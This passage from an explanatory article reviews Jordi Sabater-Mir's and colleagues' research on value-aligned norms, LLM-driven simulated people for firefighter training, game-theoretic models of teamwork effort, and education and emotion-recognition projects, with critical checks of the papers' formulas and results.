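The incremental tax does slightly better because it takes a larger share of β's gain of 9 than of a gain of 6. The flat tax changes nothing because it multiplies both agents' gains by two thirds, which keeps their ratio the same.

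Since people understand equality differently, the paper also gives α three other preferences, in which its own gain matters more and more. Sierra and colleagues ran 20,000 sampled games of ten rounds for each case. One agent always made the same move while the other chose at random. They reported these norms as best aligned:

| What α prefers | α always cooperates | α always defects | β always cooperates | β always defects |
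|---|---|---|---|---|
| More equality | Incremental | Incremental | Incremental | Incremental |
| More equality, if α's gain is not lower | Tie | Tie | Tie | Incremental |
| More gain for α, if equality is not lower | Tie | Tie | Tie | Incremental |
| More gain for α, whatever the equality | No tax, then flat, then incremental | No tax and incremental level, flat no better | Tie | No tax and incremental level, ahead of flat |

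An agent that cares only about equality therefore always favours the incremental tax. Agents with the two mixed preferences favour it only when β always defects and gets ahead. Sierra and colleagues reported a tie under every preference when both agents chose at random.

### Testing the model

Some of these results do not follow from the formulas as printed. All four preferences depend only on ratios between gains, so the flat tax should tie with no tax in every case, but the bottom row of the table ranks it below no tax in two cases. When α always cooperates, it gains 6, 4 or 3 each time β also cooperates, depending on the tax, and the reported ranking follows those amounts. But the formula divides the increase in α's gains by their new total, which cancels out these differences.

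The tie between two random players is also doubtful. Sierra and colleagues attribute it to random play leading to an egalitarian society, but this is true only on average, and in a single game one player usually ends up ahead. Over two rounds, the average final inequality works out at 0.46 without tax and 0.41 with the incremental tax, so an agent that values equality should still prefer the tax.

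A more basic problem concerns the preference for more personal gain "only if equality is not lower". Since accumulated gains never fall, its formula comes down to half of α's proportional gain minus half of β's:

½ · [(x′ − x) / x′ − (y′ − y) / y′]

If only α defects, without being taxed, and the state moves from (6, 6) to (15, 6), the score is ½ · (9/15 − 0) = +0.3, although equality has fallen. If both cooperate and reach (12, 12), the score is 0. The formula therefore measures whether α is growing faster than β, which is close to the opposite of its description. The definition of alignment can still be sound, but its result depends on how well the formula represents the value.

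The example also shows the danger of judging a norm by one value. Under the incremental tax, two cooperators keep 3 each, the same as two defectors. The tax that scores best on equality therefore removes everything the pair could gain by cooperating, and a preference based only on equality cannot reflect that loss.

### Limits and later work

Sierra and colleagues treat all transitions as equally likely. They concede that this is unrealistic, since norms make some states easier to reach and agents do not choose at random. The assumption leaves out much of what norms are for, because a norm can then change what an action yields but not which action an agent picks. In the Valencia game, a free message about how much to contribute would not change any payoff, so the formula would give the same alignment with or without it, even though adding the message to punishment made a difference to real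 players. Sierra and colleagues suggest giving less weight to improbable paths, or more weight to states in the distant future.

Montes and Sierra (2022) changed the calculation in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*. They simulate a society many times under a set of norms and average the scores of the final states. For the pure equality preference, this is a smaller change than it seems, because the 2021 formula scores each step as the inequality before it minus the inequality after it, so the values between the start and end of a path already cancel out.

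Montes and Sierra's method can include agents that make decisions. It also answers the question of which set of norms is best aligned, which the 2021 paper had posed but not solved. They tested it on 200 agents who pay taxes into a fund that grows by 5% and is then paid back to them. Ten of the agents always try to evade. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the best candidates found so far, searched for the best tax rates, shares of the fund, chance of catching evaders and fines. For equality, measured by how evenly wealth was spread, the best norms scored 0.95 out of a possible 1, but under those norms most of the evaders became the richest agents. For fairness, which meant having the evaders end up in the poorest fifth, the best score was 0.93. When they multiplied the two scores together, so that a set of norms had to do well on both, the best they found was 0.66.

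Values can be combined in ways other than multiplication, and the 2021 paper leaves open how to combine one person's values and how to combine the scores of several people. It notes that with a plain average, it does not matter whether the values or the people are combined first. With other methods, the order can matter a great deal. Suppose Anna scores a change at 0.8 for security and −0.2 for privacy, while Marc scores it the other way round. If each person's overall score is the lower of the two, both get −0.2, and so does the group, which counts against the change. If the group averages each value first, it gets 0.3 for both, and the lower of these is 0.3, which counts in favour of the change. Riad, Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) address part of this problem with an evolutionary search for norms that serve several values at once among agents that differ from one another.

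Sierra and colleagues say that preferences between states should depend on relevant properties of each state, such as whether men and women receive the same salary, but leave the general rule to future work. In *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023) describe the earlier model as an exception in a field that usually takes the link between norms and values as given. They replace preferences between states with judgements of actions. For each value, they score how praiseworthy it is to perform an action and, separately, how praiseworthy it is not to perform it. A norm promotes the value if it obliges people to perform a praiseworthy action and demotes the value if it prohibits one.

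Serramia and colleagues illustrate this with answers from the 2017 European Values Study on divorce and on same-sex couples as parents. They treat religion and permissiveness as the competing values. For Sweden and the Czech Republic, their method recommends permitting both divorce and adoption by same-sex couples, and for Albania it recommends prohibiting both. They weight each value by the share of respondents in the corresponding group, religious or non-religious, and take the value's judgements from that group's average answers. The score for permitting something is therefore the average answer of the whole sample. In this example, alignment with a society's values means agreement with its average opinion, with no separate protection for the minority that a prohibition would affect. Serramia and colleagues list the method's utilitarian character among its limitations, along with the assumption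 that the society's values are already known.

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues try to learn the values instead. Their method infers what each value means from experts' comparisons of pairs of options, then infers from an agent's choices how much weight it gives to each value. In their example, a driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability. A short route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. With efficiency counted double, the totals are −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the motorway, so the driver takes the motorway even though it scores lower on efficiency.

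Their model gives each transition its own probability, which can include the chance that someone who breaks a norm gets caught, but it does not represent the norms themselves. It also requires everyone to agree on what each value means and to differ only in how much they care about it. The 2021 model does not require that agreement, since two agents can use different formulas for equality, but someone has to write each formula by hand.

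## Present research: simulated people, teamwork and education

Trust and reputation has been the least active in recent years of the five research lines that IIIA-CSIC lists for Sabater-Mir. He published an article on reputation in peer review in 2018 and a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Gossip and Reputation* in 2019. The bibliography page *Jordi Sabater-Mir*, which runs to 2025, lists no later title on trust or reputation. His work on cognitive agents and simulation continued in a project on training firefighters, and his work on recommender systems shifted towards schools. The institute's page lists no current doctoral students.

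### Simulated people for firefighter training

Between 2014 and 2017, Sabater-Mir led two projects on social simulation with cognitive agents. In September 2021, he began coordinating RHYMAS, a three-year project on simulations for emergency training, with €76,351 from Spain's science ministry. RHYMAS worked with Catalonia's school for firefighters, civil protection and rural agents on software for large exercises that would need fewer people to run. The simulated victims, bystanders and colleagues therefore have to behave believably without anyone controlling them.

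Everything in a RHYMAS simulation, even a car or a fire extinguisher, is an agent with two parts. A Python program controls its behaviour, and a game engine gives it a body in a three-dimensional scene and sends back what it perceives. The two parts exchange messages, so they can run on separate computers.

Game designers often control such characters with behaviour trees, which specify what to do in each situation. The developer has to foresee every situation, and a large tree is hard to check for errors. In *LLM Reasoner and Automated Planner* (2025, first presented in 2024), Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir use a large language model for part of the decision. Such a model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue the text it is given. Its answers are often plausible even when they are not the best, and a simulated bystander only needs to behave plausibly.

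The language model only chooses the agent's goal. The agent's program first analyses the scene and lists the available goals, which are of five kinds: do nothing, save someone, put out a fire, heal someone or call the firefighters. It then describes the scene in plain sentences, adds a line about the character's role and priorities, and prompts the model to pick one goal. Each goal has two forms, an English phrase for the model and a logical condition for the planner. For instance, "Take Peter out of the fire" corresponds to the condition that Peter is in the safe zone.

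An automated planner then works out the actions. It needs a description of the present state, the goal and a list of possible actions, each with its requirements and effects. Suppose a firefighter is standing by a burning car and the extinguisher is somewhere else. The firefighter must hold the extinguisher to put out the fire, and must be where it is to take it. The planner returns four steps: go to the extinguisher, take it, go back to the car, put out the fire. If the state of the scene changes, the planner makes a new plan. The program consults the language model again only when the agent perceives something new.

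A planner cannot decide which goal matters most. A language model can, but it may propose impossible steps, and a game engine cannot carry out instructions in prose. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt describes a person inside a fire, and the model's reply refers to a "burning building", which is not in the prompt. The mistake is harmless because the program needs only the number of the chosen option.

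The BDI agents in Sabater-Mir's earlier work chose goals by calculating with explicit desires and probabilities. With a language model, the designer no longer has to supply those numbers, but cannot adjust them either, which caused difficulties in the tests.

Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir tested the agent on a single scene, with Peter inside a burning car, an extinguisher nearby and a safe zone. They wrote five characters: Peter, a passer-by, a paramedic, a firefighter who puts saving people first and another who puts fighting fires first. They tried nine set-ups, with the characters alone, in pairs or, once, in a group of four. They used a small version of Mistral, an open model from 2023, which answered in about half a second on a mid-range computer.

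The agents consistently tried to rescue Peter or to help in some other way, such as calling the firefighters. The firefighter whose priority was saving people always did so, and put out the fire when nobody was in danger. The one whose priority was putting out fires usually did that, but sometimes tried to rescue Peter instead. The paramedic and the passer-by also tended to attempt a rescue, contrary to their descriptions. To keep the passer-by out of danger, the researchers had to write explicitly that it would take no risks if someone more qualified was there.

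This could be a drawback in training, since an instructor may want a bystander who panics or gets in the way. Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir suggest a decision tree that calls the language model only at some end points. They also suggest trying larger models, which may stay in role more consistently.

The evidence for plausibility is thin. Only the researchers themselves judged it, and they report neither the number of runs nor a comparison with a behaviour tree. A developer still has to write the kinds of goal and the possible actions by hand. The agent can choose sensibly in a combination of circumstances nobody foresaw, but it cannot break a car window, for example, unless someone programmed that action.

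### How much each member of a team will work

The simulated people in RHYMAS have to look human to an observer. López de Aberasturi Gómez, Sierra and Sabater-Mir (2024) study a more abstract question in *Grounded Predictions of Teamwork as a One-Shot Game*, which is how much each member of a team will contribute if nobody can force them to. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the work in 2025.

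In their experiments, each of two agents has 10 units of time and decides what share of it, a, to spend on a task. An agent with expertise p then produces g = 10 · a · p units of work. The team's output is

G = (g₁^ρ + g₂^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ depends on the type of task. With ρ = 1, the contributions add up, as when two people write different parts of a report. With a large negative ρ, the output is close to the smaller contribution, as in an orchestra whose weakest player can spoil the performance. With a large positive ρ, it is close to the larger one, as when several batteries fire at an incoming missile and only the best shot counts.

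Both agents receive the same mark, between 0 and 10, which rises steeply around a pass mark b:

σ(G) = 10 / (1 + e^(−2(G − b)))

An agent's payoff is its mark multiplied by the square of its free time, so free time counts for more than the mark.

Suppose two agents with expertise 0.5 share a task in which work adds up and the pass mark is 5. If both spend 52% of their time on the task, they produce 5.2 units, get a mark of 6.0 and have a payoff of 138 each. If one cut its share to 40%, the mark would drop to 3.1 and its payoff to 112. If it raised its share to 60% instead, the mark would rise to 7.7, but its payoff would still fall to 123 because of the lost free time. Neither agent can gain by changing only its own share, so 52% each is a Nash equilibrium.

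López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues worked out the equilibria mathematically, then tested whether simple learners would find them. Each learner is a "multi-armed bandit", a name that comes from slot machines. It has 101 arms, one for every whole percentage of its time from 0 to 100, and does not know in advance what any of them pays. After pulling an arm and receiving a payoff R, it corrects its estimate Q for that arm:

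Q ← Q + l · (R − Q)

where l shrinks over time. It pulls arms with high estimates more often but still tries others. It has no information about its partner, whose choices affect it only through the payoffs. The game is "one-shot" because the agents cannot reward or punish each other for what happened before. They play it 50,000 times only in order to learn.

In 140 experiments with different expertise, tasks and pass marks, the teams' output matched the predicted equilibria almost exactly, with a goodness of fit of 0.992 out of 1. Whether teams with even or uneven expertise did better depended on the type of task. The table compares two teams with the same average expertise at a pass mark of 5. The figures for tasks where members' work is added together follow from the shares of time the agents chose.

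| Type of task | Output with expertise 0.5 and 0.5 | Output with expertise 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller contribution counts most | 2.65 | 1.63 |
| Work adds up | 5.20 | 5.22 |
| Larger contribution counts most | 3.89 | 5.00 |

The social psychologist Ivan Steiner had proposed this pattern for human groups, and López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues take the results as confirmation. But much of the agreement was to be expected, because the formula for G already makes the weaker member decisive in one type of task and the stronger member decisive in another.

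The pass mark also affected how agents shared the work. On a task where contributions add up, an agent with expertise 0.3 paired with one of 0.9 did no work at pass marks of 3 and 5, while its partner worked 41% and 61% of the time, respectively. At a pass mark of 7, the weaker agent worked 20% of the time and the stronger one 73%. A higher pass mark could also discourage effort. On a task where the larger contribution counts most, agents with expertise 0.5 cut their average working time by 36% when the pass mark rose from 5 to 7.

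In tasks where the agents' work is added together, raising the pass mark from 3 to 5 increased the average working time of the least skilled agents by 97% and that of the most skilled by 45%. For these tasks, the figures do not support the conclusion by López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues that the less skilled agents responded less to the difficulty of the assessment.

In a final experiment, they replaced the gradual mark with a pass-or-fail mark, a case that their mathematical analysis does not cover. Every team then reached the pass mark of 5, even two agents with expertise 0.3, which had produced only 3.8 under the gradual mark. But whenever the partners' expertise differed by 0.4 or more, the weaker one left all the work to the stronger. Under the gradual mark, this had happened only in the most unequal pair.

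It is uncertain how far these results apply to people. The students in the Valencia experiment contributed even before anyone could punish or send messages, which purely self-interested players would not have done. The bandits have no norms, reputations or sense of fairness, so a human team might share the work more evenly. The bandits also worked only in pairs, and each placed the same value on free time.

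### Lesson planning and an installation about emotions

Sabater-Mir has also worked on education more directly. From May 2021 to February 2023 he led the institute's part of ADDIA, a project to build an AI platform for personalised, competence-based learning. He also led its part of NanoMOOCs, which ran from late 2019 to 2022 and dealt with a new audiovisual format for teaching. In 2022 he, López de Aberasturi Gómez and Sierra published *Probabilistic Models for Competence Assessment in Education*. In 2023 he, Pere Garcia-Calvés and three others published a paper on recommender systems that help teachers plan lessons.

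The lesson-planning paper uses a multi-recommender system, in which several specialised programs assess the same case from different angles and the system combines their assessments into one. Tütüncü, Lemus and colleagues soon used this design for a very different purpose in Commonaiverse, an installation at the Centre de Cultura Contemporània de Barcelona from October 2023 to March 2024. They describe how they did so in *Teaching AI to Feel* (2025), which Sabater-Mir co-wrote.

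Commonaiverse is designed to recognise emotions from whole-body movements. At least two visitors enter a closed room and act out emotions, for example by crouching to show sadness, while software tracks 17 points on each body. The visitors then move freely, and the system estimates which emotions they are expressing. One recommender analyses the speed and size of their movements, another the number of people and their positions, and a third how the emotions change during the session. The combined estimate controls lasers and music, so a change from joy to melancholy shifts the music from a major to a minor key.

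Tütüncü and colleagues do not report how often the guesses were right. Their clearest finding was that the LED wall lights in early versions of the room drew visitors' attention away from one another, so the team replaced them with lasers projected onto fabric. The team also wanted participants to define emotions for themselves, but the system still starts from four predefined categories: happiness, relaxation, anger and sadness.

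The paper's five authors also criticise using emotion recognition to monitor people at work or in policing without their explicit consent. Sabater-Mir's institute page and the invited talks listed on his CV, the last from 2012, include no public statement of his own about the risks or regulation of AI.
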